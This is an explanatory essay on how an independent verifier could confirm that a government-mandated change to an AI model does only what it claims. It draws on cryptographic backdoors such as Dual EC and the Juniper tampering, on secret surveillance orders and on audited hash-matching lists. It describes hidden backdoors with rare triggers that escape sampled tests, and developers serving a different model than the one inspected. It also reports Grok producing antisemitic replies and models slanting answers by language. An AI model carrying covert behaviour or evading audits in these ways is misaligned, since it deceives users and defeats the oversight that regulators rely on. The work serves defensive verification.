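# Verifying that a state-mandated change to an AI model does only what it claims

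## What states require of AI models, and what has to be verified

Governments increasingly tell AI developers how their models must behave. A state may require by law, order, contract or condition of approval that a model refuse certain requests or keep certain content out of its answers. The developer then alters the model, or the filters around it, to comply. Such an alteration is a mandated change, and its stated purpose is the written description of what it should do. The verification problem is how a verifier, who is neither the state nor the developer, could confirm that the change does what is described and nothing else.

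Suppose an electoral commission orders the developer of a popular chat model to make it withhold opinion polls during the 48 hours before a national election. Once the developer has updated the model, anyone with an account can see that it withholds the polls during that period. It is much harder to tell whether the same update also made the model slightly more favourable to the governing party when people ask about pensions or taxes.

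The original model is the model before the update, and the changed model is the model after it. A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour outside the stated purpose. The new warmth is a side effect if it is an accident, but it is covert behaviour if someone put it there and hid it. A backdoor is covert behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a date.

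### The parts of a model that a mandate can reach

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. After "The latest poll puts the", the token "governing" might get a high score and "banana" a very low one. The scores are then converted to probabilities using a standard formula, in which the probability of a token with score z is exp(z) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, so a verifier has to compare distributions of answers rather than two single answers.

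A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Large models have billions of them or more. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which differ with each input. A verifier with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets the verifier examine the weights and activations.

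Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. To obey the poll order, a developer might write a few thousand questions about polls, pair each with a polite refusal, and train the model until refusals become likely. This can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. For a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the model computes with W + BA. The full grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin grids together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The developer can ship the thin grids as a separate file, called an adapter, and attach or remove it as needed. A small adapter can still have a large effect, since BA can alter every entry of W.

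A developer can also comply without changing the weights, by using a filter or a system prompt. A filter is a separate list or classifier that blocks, reroutes or alters the model's inputs or outputs. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. One line about polls might satisfy the commission.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare the cost and depth of these options at three stages. Filtering the data before the main training run requires enormous computing resources and access to the whole training process, but it has the deepest effect, because a model cannot readily repeat what it never saw. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and a moderate to high budget, and its effects persist, though determined users can often get around them. Run-time controls such as filters and system prompts cost little and leave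 the model's knowledge unchanged. A developer can switch them on or off without retraining, which matters a good deal for verification.

### What current mandates touch

China's mandate covers every one of these stages. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China enacted in August 2023, require anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". That phrase is too broad to give engineers much guidance. The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 1, 2025. Developers must discard any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must screen user input with keywords, classifiers or other means, and the standard recommends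 a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly. It also lists safety fine-tuning as one technique they may use. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to the disclosure of trade secrets.

The standard also describes two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The second bank covers China's political system, history, customs and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so developers have to check whether the model refuses too much as well as too little. A test of refusals would miss an answer that is fluent and lawful but slanted. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say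 it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, while Ball and Hackemann cite reports that testing in practice is more extensive than the text describes, with 20,000 to 70,000 questions per developer.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps applies to the product as a whole. Since December 2, 2026, it has covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Under the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nobody may market a system intended to produce such images. A general image generator may stay on the market even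 if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, provided that its developer has put reasonable safeguards in place. The recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, run-time guardrails, filters and abuse detection, and the developer chooses among them.

In the United States, the mandate comes through federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what its title calls "Woke AI" in the federal government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, turned the order into contract terms. Agencies that buy a language model must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user asks for those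 judgments or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) restated this requirement in a May letter about its own purchasing.

The wording has since softened. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued its own AI clause, effective October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to give accurate and objective answers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley Rein, 2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the clause is in use but formal rulemaking is still to come. The budget office's memorandum applies alongside the clause and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. One provision of the clause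 is a particular problem for verification because it lets the government test a contractor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". This list is a poor stated purpose because the government can add to it later, and nobody can check a change against a description that is still open.

States can also single out one product, as in the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most mandates resemble the Chinese, European and American rules, which prescribe an outcome and leave the edit to the developer. This is reasonable, because legislators do not know which technique will work and techniques age quickly, but it makes verification harder. If the electoral commission had ordered the developer to add 200 specified phrases to a block list, a verifier could compare the list with the order. Thousands of different edits could comply with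 an order to withhold polls, and they would differ in what else they do.

Disclosure narrows the gap somewhat. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask a vendor what it modified to comply with another government's regulation, and which filters, system prompts or fine-tuning a reseller added to someone else's model. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable, so an agency then gets the vendor's own account of the change.

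### Who might add something, and what can go wrong honestly

The first party to suspect is the state, which writes the order and may want more than it announces. According to Ball and Hackemann, governments mostly lack the means to build leading models and instead use the law to work through the companies that do. Governments could stretch a category such as "harmful content" to cover dissent. In the poll example, a ministry might supply the training examples and include a few hundred that flatter the governing party.

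A developer has the most direct control over its model and can change it without anyone's help. It could also use an order as cover for its own changes, by telling users who notice a difference that the commission required it. Owners do intervene, as the case of Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows. Ball and Hackemann recount that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and that the model's tone shifted soon afterwards.

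A contractor that writes fine-tuning examples, or resells the model with its own filter on top, can also add something that neither the state nor the developer knows about. The most remote culprit is someone who poisons training data by planting texts where a developer is likely to collect them. There is already evidence that public text can carry one government's preferences into other countries' models, though it concerns censorship in general rather than a targeted attack. Ball and Hackemann point to studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese state's influence on the Chinese text available for training.

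They argue more broadly that alignment methods, the techniques for making models follow human intentions and values, work regardless of whose intentions those are. Refusal training can stop a model from discussing a massacre just as well as it can stop one from explaining how to make a bomb. They reply to the objections that governments that want censorship can simply ban foreign models, and that courts and constitutions restrain the state in liberal democracies. They partly accept the second objection, but note that this protection depends on the rule of law and on the state's practical ability to check compliance. The paper matches techniques to reported cases and contains no experiment of its own, so it cannot establish how common hidden abuse is. Even so, a verifier cannot infer the motive for a change from the method used to make it. The paper also notes that requiring developers to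 disclose their methods to the authorities does not help when the state itself is the malicious party.

When a mandated change does more than it claims, often nobody will have intended the extra effects. For example, fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about opinion polls adjusts weights that the model also uses to answer questions about election dates, survey methods and the parties themselves, so it can become more reluctant on those topics too. Changes that leave the weights untouched can also have side effects. Ball and Hackemann relate that after xAI changed Grok's system prompt, in part to make the model more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler and produced antisemitic replies. Good behaviour in one language also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. In a small test by Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a Taiwanese legislator put ten questions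 on Taiwan's status to each model, and DeepSeek's chat model met Ko's standard on five in Chinese and one in English.

### Three claims

"The change does only what it claims" is too vague to test. It combines three separate claims, about compliance, containment and identity.

Let x be an input, meaning everything the model receives: the user's words, the earlier conversation, the system prompt and, if provided, the date. Let P₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model answers x with y, and P₁(y | x) the same probability for the changed model, with any filters counted as part of the model. The scope S is the set of inputs the order covers. For each x in S, A(x) is the set of answers the order permits.

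The compliance claim is that, inside the scope, the changed model nearly always gives a permitted answer:

> P₁(A(x) | x) ≥ 1 − ε, for every x in S

Here ε is the failure rate the state will accept. China's 90 percent threshold resembles this formula with ε = 0.1, but it averages over a sample of questions, so a model can pass even if it fails some of them every time.

The containment claim is that, outside the scope, the two models behave alike up to a stated tolerance δ:

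> D(P₀(· | x), P₁(· | x)) ≤ δ, for every x not in S

D measures the distance between two distributions. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P₀(y | x) − P₁(y | x)| over all possible answers y. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers. For example, if the original model favors the governing party's pension plan 50% of the time when asked to compare the parties' plans, and the changed model favors it 58% of the time, then D is at least 0.08 and the update fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

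Containment is simpler if the developer only adds a filter. The weights stay the same, so outside the scope the models differ only where the filter fires by mistake. The filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs on which this happens.

Fine-tuning gives no such shortcut, and the formula sets a very strict standard. If the changed model's probabilities differ from the original's by one part in a thousand at each token, the distance over a 500-token answer can reach 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39, and all of it may be harmless variation in wording. A verifier will therefore usually compare some feature of the answers, such as which party they present more favorably, and set the tolerance on that feature. The verifier will then miss any difference in features that nobody thought to measure.

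The words "for every x" are important because an average over typical questions could miss a backdoor. A verifier can estimate an average from a sample, but a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one question in ten million could reverse the answer each time and still raise the average distance by no more than 0.0000001.

The compliance check also has a weakness. The two models are supposed to differ inside the scope, so the original model can't serve as a standard of comparison there, and the result depends on how narrowly A(x), the set of permitted answers, is defined. For example, a reply that declines to give polls but adds that the government's record speaks for itself would satisfy a rule that only requires withholding polls. Unless A(x) is limited to something like a plain refusal, covert behaviour inside the scope can pass.

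The identity claim is that the model in use is the one the verifier checked, with the same weights, filters and system prompt. Chat models run on the developer's servers, and users see only the answers. A developer could show the verifier one model and serve the public another, or change the system prompt after the inspection. According to Will, the American clause requires contractors to announce within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, but this relies on the contractor to notice the change, judge it material and report it.

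### Why the edge of the scope is hard to define

Compliance and containment both depend on S, which comes from a sentence in ordinary language. For example, "opinion polls in the 48 hours before an election" could be read to include or exclude a question about who will win on Sunday, a request to translate a newspaper article that quotes a poll, a request for betting odds or last month's polling average, or a student's question about why pollsters got the 1948 American election wrong. Reasonable people would disagree about which of these requests belong in S, and the changed model must refuse those that do and answer the others exactly as before.

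Careful drafting helps, but it makes the text longer. The European Union uses one very long recital to set out the limits of its ban on intimate images. Cartoonish bodies fall outside the ban, as do medical images and clothing try-on tools if the person consents. Users may change the background of an existing intimate picture, but not in any way that increases the exposure. Even so, the model's input may not contain the fact that decides whether a request is legal. Two users can upload the same photograph with the same request, one with the subject's consent and one without. The law allows the first and prohibits the second, but the model receives identical data. The poll order has the same problem, because the input may not show the date or which country's election law applies to the user.

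The natural remedy is a border zone, a set of disputed inputs that count as neither inside nor outside S, where the verifier applies neither formula. Without one, an honest developer would fail verification over cases on which nobody agrees. But the model's behaviour in the zone goes unchecked, and the state and the developer, whose claims the verifier is there to test, can negotiate the zone's size. In the election example, "Who is going to win on Sunday?" is a clear candidate for the border zone, but it is also the question where a slight tilt towards one political party would matter most.

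## Lessons from the dispute over government access to encrypted messages

Cryptographers have argued about a similar problem for more than thirty years. Messaging services such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. Police and intelligence agencies want to be able to read them with a warrant, which engineers call exceptional access. A state that orders this access promises, much as the electoral commission does in the poll example, that the change will do only the one thing described. In 1993 the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced Clipper, an encryption system that also encrypted a copy of each key with a key known to the government. The agency called this goal NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

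### A secret in a published standard

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random-number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in June 2006. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers. A generator stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Its internal state must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can compute all later numbers and the keys made from them.

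Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point P to itself s times, written sP, is easy. Working back from sP to s is so hard that much of modern cryptography rests on it. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From a secret state s₁, the generator computes an output and its next state:

> r₁ = x(s₁Q) and s₂ = x(s₁P)

Here x( ) returns the first coordinate of a point. The generator outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of r₁ and keeps s₂ secret.

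Some number d exists for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can try all 65,536 values of the two missing bytes, recover the point s₁Q and multiply it by d:

> d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of the result is the next state, which lets the attacker predict all later output. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* (Shumow and Ferguson, 2007) describes this attack and points out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. A dishonest designer can pick d first and compute Q from it, and nobody can tell by looking at Q whether it was made this way or picked by an honest designer who never learned d.

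*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key amounts to d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he could not discuss it in public. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard after 2007, saying it had no evidence that anyone held d. It withdrew its recommendation in 2013, after a *New York Times* article based on documents from Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness.

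In 2008, Juniper Networks built the Dual EC generator into the operating system of its NetScreen devices, with a Q of its own. These devices run virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels that connect offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that in 2012 an intruder had changed the first coordinate of Q, along with the expected answer in a built-in self-test. These small edits let whoever knew the new d decrypt traffic. Juniper shipped the altered software for three years before announcing in December 2015 that it had discovered the tampering. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted three test connections from the recorded traffic alone.

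Juniper had assured customers in 2013 that Dual EC could not hurt them, because a second generator scrambled its output before anyone saw it. In the default configuration the second generator never ran, because a subroutine set a shared loop counter to 32 and the loop that should have called the generator stopped once the counter passed 31. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the bug. Several experienced researchers also missed it, even though they knew that the routine probably contained one.

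A verifier could not have caught this change by black-box testing, which would only have compared the two versions' behaviour. Checkoway and colleagues note that, to anyone who did not know d, the output with the intruder's Q appears to have been indistinguishable from the output of earlier versions.

Designers usually answer suspicion about a constant by publishing the recipe that produced it. A designer might feed a well-known phrase into a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short, unpredictable value, and derive Q from the result. Anyone can rerun the recipe, and the designer could not have worked backwards from a chosen d. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. They would have ruled out this kind of backdoor in Dual EC, but they protect less well against a flaw that some constants have by chance, because a designer can choose among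 many well-known phrases, hash functions and ways of combining them. A designer who privately tries a million recipes can publish the one that happens to yield a one-in-a-million weakness, with an innocent explanation.

### Keys under doormats, and a ghost in the chat

Five months before Juniper's announcement, fifteen computer scientists and security experts warned against building in access at all. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015) gives three main reasons. First, modern systems delete each temporary key after use so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages, and guaranteed access would mean giving up this protection. Second, access mechanisms add complexity, and security engineers find it hard to test a feature whose workings are partly secret. Third, whoever holds the access keys becomes a target for hostile intelligence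 services. *Keys Under Doormats* also asks which governments would get access, since if a company builds it for one, others will soon ask for it too.

The Juniper case showed a further danger, which is that an intruder can alter an existing access mechanism to work with their own key instead of stealing the original. Checkoway and colleagues observe that adding such a mechanism to a program without one usually requires extensive and conspicuous changes, while a tiny edit is enough to subvert one that already exists.

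Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied to this line of argument in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare. They thought the debate had been too abstract and proposed principles for judging specific designs. Under these principles, access should be targeted and never unlimited, and it should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. Agencies should not expect access to succeed every time, and the public should have enough information to judge how agencies use it. Levy and Robinson rejected a master key. As an example of another approach, they suggested that a provider could silently add an investigator to a chat as an extra participant, without changing the encryption.

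Critics called this participant the "ghost". In a 2019 open letter, Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories objected that the app would have to conceal the newcomer from the people in the chat, who could then no longer rely on it to show who was listening. I find it hard to reconcile that with the principle about trust, unless "fundamentally" is read as allowing a change of this kind.

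Every user's app would also contain the concealment code, whether or not anyone ever turned it on them.

### Orders that nobody may disclose

British law lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice requires the company to build and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorize surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company applied. Section 255(8) of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids the company to reveal the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission.

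In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and photos with keys stored only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the setting for British users and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the latest round, write that the government first wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025. That August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new order. Apple's first claim lapsed because of an unspecified "change of circumstances", and it brought a second in July 2026.

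On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had ever confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. The judges inferred that officials had authorized the newspaper briefings about the notice, and reasoned that confirming it would therefore tell adversaries little. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), published by a community news site, reported that new British users still could not turn the setting on as of November 21.

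*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. This is a rough statement of purpose, but outsiders cannot compare it with the notice itself. Without the notice's text, a verifier has no scope S and no set of permitted answers, so outsiders cannot test compliance or containment. They can still observe that a product changed, as British users did when a security setting disappeared, although Apple could not lawfully tell them why.

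Courts can examine material that the public cannot see. The tribunal divided its September hearing into an open part, a private part without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim, and a closed part that also excluded Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the absent parties' interests. This is a working example of a check under secrecy, though the lawyer's task was to argue about disclosure, not to test software. The check is also limited because the tribunal held in 2025 that it must accept the government's assessment of harm to national security unless that assessment was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains. The 2026 ruling depended on how much the press already knew. An order to a less famous company, with no leaks, might well have stayed secret.

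Australia tried to limit what secret orders can require. Its Assistance and Access Act of 2018 forbids the authorities to require a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness that a company introduces only into a particular person's devices does not count, unless it endangers other people's data. This limit is a legal version of the containment claim. A company that doubts whether a proposed capability notice respects the limit can ask for an assessment by a former judge and a technical expert with a security clearance. They examine the proposal before the company builds anything, so their report cannot establish what the finished software does. Unauthorized disclosure of information about a notice is a crime, but companies may publish how many notices they have received over a period of at least six months.

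### Committing to a secret, and proving something about it

Cryptography can partly solve the problems caused by keeping orders secret. On the day a court approves a secret order, it could publish a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the order's text without revealing it. When the court released the order years later, anyone could check that nobody had changed the text.

Small numbers are enough to show how this works. Keep only the remainder after division by 23, so that 24 becomes 1. To commit to order number m, the court picks a random r from 0 to 10 and publishes

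> C = 2ᵐ × 3ʳ

For m = 4 and r = 6, this is 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Publishing the 3 reveals nothing about the order number, because every order number from 0 to 10 would produce it with some r. When the court later reveals 4 and 6, anyone can repeat the calculation.

The court could pretend that it had committed to order 5 only if it knew which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3. That power is easy to find here (2⁸ = 256), and a cheat can use it to work out that m = 5 and r = 10 also give 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the power, except someone who chose the two bases and secretly built one from the other. Dual EC had the same trapdoor, and the bases of a commitment scheme need the same kind of public explanation.

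A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose the developer has also published a commitment to the order it received, using m = 4 and r = 2, which leaves 6. The court and the developer want to show that their two orders match, without revealing the number. If the orders match, dividing 3 by 6 cancels the powers of 2 and leaves a pure power of 3. In remainders the result is 12, since 6 × 12 = 72 leaves 3, and 12 is what 3⁴ leaves. It is therefore enough for them to prove that they know the exponent w = 4:

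1. The prover picks a random k, say 7, and publishes a = 3⁷, which leaves 2.
2. The checker sends a random challenge e, say 5.
3. The prover answers with k + e × w = 27. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so this becomes s = 5.
4. The checker confirms that 3ˢ equals a × 12ᵉ. Both leave 13.

A prover who did not know w could prepare for only one of the eleven challenges and would usually fail, and with realistically large numbers the chance of success is negligible. The checker learns nothing about w because the random k masks it. Software often derives the challenge from a hash of the earlier values, so that anyone can check the proof later without taking part.

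### Warrants that leave a trace

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) used these tools to ask whether police could have access that they cannot use in secret. Their design involves users, police, a judge and a ledger, which is a public record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. The system's builders fix the rules in advance as exact functions of a warrant w. The policy function p(w) returns 1 if the system permits the warrant, and could, for example, limit the number of targets. The transparency function t(w) determines what information the public gets. The scope function θ returns 1 if the warrant covers a given message, based on metadata such as sender and recipient, and 0 if it does not.

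In the simpler version, police can read only messages that people send after a warrant becomes active:

1. Police request a warrant. The judge checks that p(w) = 1 and signs it.
2. Police post three things on the ledger: the warrant in encrypted form, the public information t(w), and a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden warrant carries the judge's signature, obeys the policy and matches the published information.
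3. The sender's app fetches the latest post and encrypts each message twice. The recipient can open the first copy. The second is a sealed computation that gives police the message if θ = 1 and nothing otherwise. The app attaches a proof that both copies contain the same message.
4. The recipient's app checks that proof and rejects a message that fails.

There is no master key to steal. Even a corrupt judge who conspires with corrupt police has to leave a public trace and stay within the policy. Green and colleagues stress that abuse remains possible and that they aim to have people notice it quickly. The guarantee assumes an honest setup, truthful metadata and apps that can reach the ledger. The general form of the sealed computation is also very inefficient. Determined criminals can encrypt a message themselves before putting it into the app.

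Police often want messages sent before they had a suspect, and the design has difficulty providing these. The sender's app would have to lock each message so that a warrant published later could open it, before anyone knows whether there will be one. The design does this with extractable witness encryption, in which a proof that certain conditions hold acts as the key. Such encryption for arbitrary conditions probably cannot exist. The paper also proves that any system with the same guarantees for old messages would yield a form of extractable witness encryption, and suggests that retrospective access may be inherently open to abuse.

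Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues (2023) reply in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* that one can reach old messages by trusting people a little more. Each user's access secret is short-lived. A changing committee jointly holds the key to one part of it, and the system's operator keeps the other part. The committee helps to decrypt only when it sees proof of a valid warrant, and each request leaves a record for an auditor. This design avoids the implausible encryption, but colluding insiders again become a risk, and the auditor is powerful. They say their example application is not yet practical because its encrypted messages are too large.

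### A public log of accepted orders

*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) proposes that a messaging company keep a public log of every interception order it accepts. Each entry would show the country, a code for the reason, the start and end dates, and a cryptographic commitment to the identifier of one target device.

To carry out an order, the company first adds the entry to the log. It then sends the device a message that opens the commitment and proves that the entry is in the log. The app checks that the identifier is its own and silently uploads an unencrypted copy of the user's data, much as a cloud backup does, until the order expires. An oversight board in each country receives every warrant with its target's name, and checks that the two match and that the warrant is legal. The company may add fake entries to obscure the number of targets, but the log cannot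 show fewer targets than there are, so mass surveillance through this channel would be obvious.

All this holds only if the app on the phone actually makes the check. Kleppmann relies on the software to do so, whereas Green and colleagues build the trace into the encryption itself. The objection from Juniper applies fully here, because an intruder who disables one check gets a finished tool for copying people's messages. Kleppmann concedes that an oversight board may be too compliant, and expects public counts to put pressure on it. He answers the worry that criminals would switch apps by saying that they cannot know whether the police run the alternative. The log also faces a legal obstacle. Under section 255(8), a company could not publish even the existence of a capability notice without the minister's consent, so the log needs the cooperation of the state it is meant to restrain.

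### What carries over to AI models

A log of this kind would suit mandated changes to models. Each entry could name the state and the date, and contain cryptographic commitments to the order's text, the original model and the changed model. The public would learn how many orders a developer had accepted and from whom. A cleared verifier could open the commitments and confirm that nobody had swapped the files. The number of entries would be a poorer guide to how many people are affected than it is for phones, because an entry in Kleppmann's log covers one device, while a single order to a developer can alter the answers that a hundred million people receive.

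The risk that others will reuse a mechanism also applies to AI models. Once a developer has built a filter that intercepts questions about polls, an intruder or a later government can make it intercept questions about strikes by editing a list. As with Juniper's constant, the edit is small because the mechanism already exists.

The analogy fails when a requirement cannot be written as a precise rule. The scope function θ returns 0 or 1 for every message, and a computer can prove that it followed the rule. Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish facts about a filter's list, as cryptographers have shown for lists of banned images. Nobody can write a comparable function for "does not favour the governing party". A developer could substitute a classifier that scores political slant, but the proof would then establish only that the model passed the classifier's test. A published recipe is also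 harder to check, because a model's weights come out of a long training run, and rerunning it, or proving that it took place as described, is far more work than hashing a phrase.

In one respect, a change to a model is easier to check than secret access to encrypted messages. Someone can read messages secretly without altering anything the victims can see. A model that favours the governing party has to do so in answers that someone sees, and anyone with access to the model from before and after the change can ask both versions the same question and compare their answers.

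## Checking filters placed around a model

The easiest filter to verify is a fixed list. Suppose the developer in the poll example obeys the electoral commission by blocking every question that contains one of 200 phrases, such as "latest poll" or "voting intention". If the developer publishes the list, a verifier can read it in a few minutes and see whether "pension reform" is on it. The verifier can also run the list over a million old questions to see which ones it would block, and anyone who repeats the test on the same questions will get the same result.

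Operators often have reasons to keep a list secret, though. People who know the banned phrases can reword their questions to get around the filter, and some lists would be dangerous to publish. Most of the work on checking a secret list grew out of Apple's plan to look for images of child sexual abuse.

### Apple's secret list

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for iCloud with a list of known child sexual abuse images. The list would come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only private body in the United States that may keep such images. NCMEC gives companies perceptual hashes of the images, which are short values designed to stay the same when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. Companies had matched photos against these hashes on their own servers for years. Apple wanted a method that would still work if it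 could not read the photos.

Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, describe the method. Apple scrambles each listed fingerprint with a secret number, puts the results in a table and sends the table to every iPhone. Remainders after division by 23 can again stand in for the elliptic curves of the real system:

1. Apple picks the secret exponent 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. One listed image has the fingerprint 4, so Apple stores 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, in one cell of the table.
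2. A phone holds a photo with fingerprint h, and h points to that cell. The phone picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and computes Q = h² × 2¹ and S = 18² × 8¹. S leaves 16.
3. The phone locks some data about the photo with a key made from S, then sends Apple the locked data and Q.
4. Apple computes Q³. If h is 4, Q leaves 9 and Q³ leaves 16, which equals S, so Apple can open the lock. If h is 3, Q leaves 18 and Q³ leaves 13, and the lock stays shut.

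In the full design, each match yields only one piece of a further key, and Apple can read nothing until the number of matches on an account passes a threshold. An Apple employee then looks at the matched photos and decides whether to report the user. The phone learns only the length of the list, not whether a photo matched. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that someone could otherwise feed in test photos and work out what was on the list.

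The same secrecy protects an operator who adds something to the list. Canetti and Kaptchuk, in *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, objected within days that a phone could not verify whether Apple was using NCMEC's list or a longer one. Apple could not check what NCMEC had put on the list, and the public could check neither organization. If somebody had added the fingerprint of a protest poster, people with a photo of it would never have found out. The employee's review offers some protection, because an honest reviewer would see a poster and take the match no further. But Canetti and Kaptchuk expected that some governments would want their own police to supply the list and perhaps do the reviewing too.

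They also found a gap in the mathematics. Bhowmick and colleagues wanted a trusted third party who knew the list to be able to certify the table. But Apple was to fill the table's spare cells with random values so that nobody could tell them from the others. An auditor therefore cannot tell a random value from the scrambled fingerprint of an extra image. Canetti and Kaptchuk considered this fairly easy to repair. Apple could, for example, derive all the filler from one secret seed and show the auditor the seed.

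Publishing the fingerprints would settle whether the filter blocks only what it is claimed to block, but it would also do harm. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports an attack that recreates likenesses of images from their perceptual hashes, which were supposed to reveal nothing about the originals. The attack worked on every commonly used type of perceptual hash. The paper concludes that the hashes need almost as much protection as the images.

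Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and later scrapped it, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*.

### Three protocols for vouching for a secret list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols that let the public check parts of such a system while the list stays secret.

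With the first, outside groups certify that they approve the list. Several child-protection organizations could each examine and sign it, and phones could be programmed not to take part without enough signatures. An operator who wanted to add a protest poster would then have to deceive or recruit enough groups to supply the required signatures. The protection depends on the groups being independent of one another and of the state. They also need some way to judge entries that the law may forbid them to look at.

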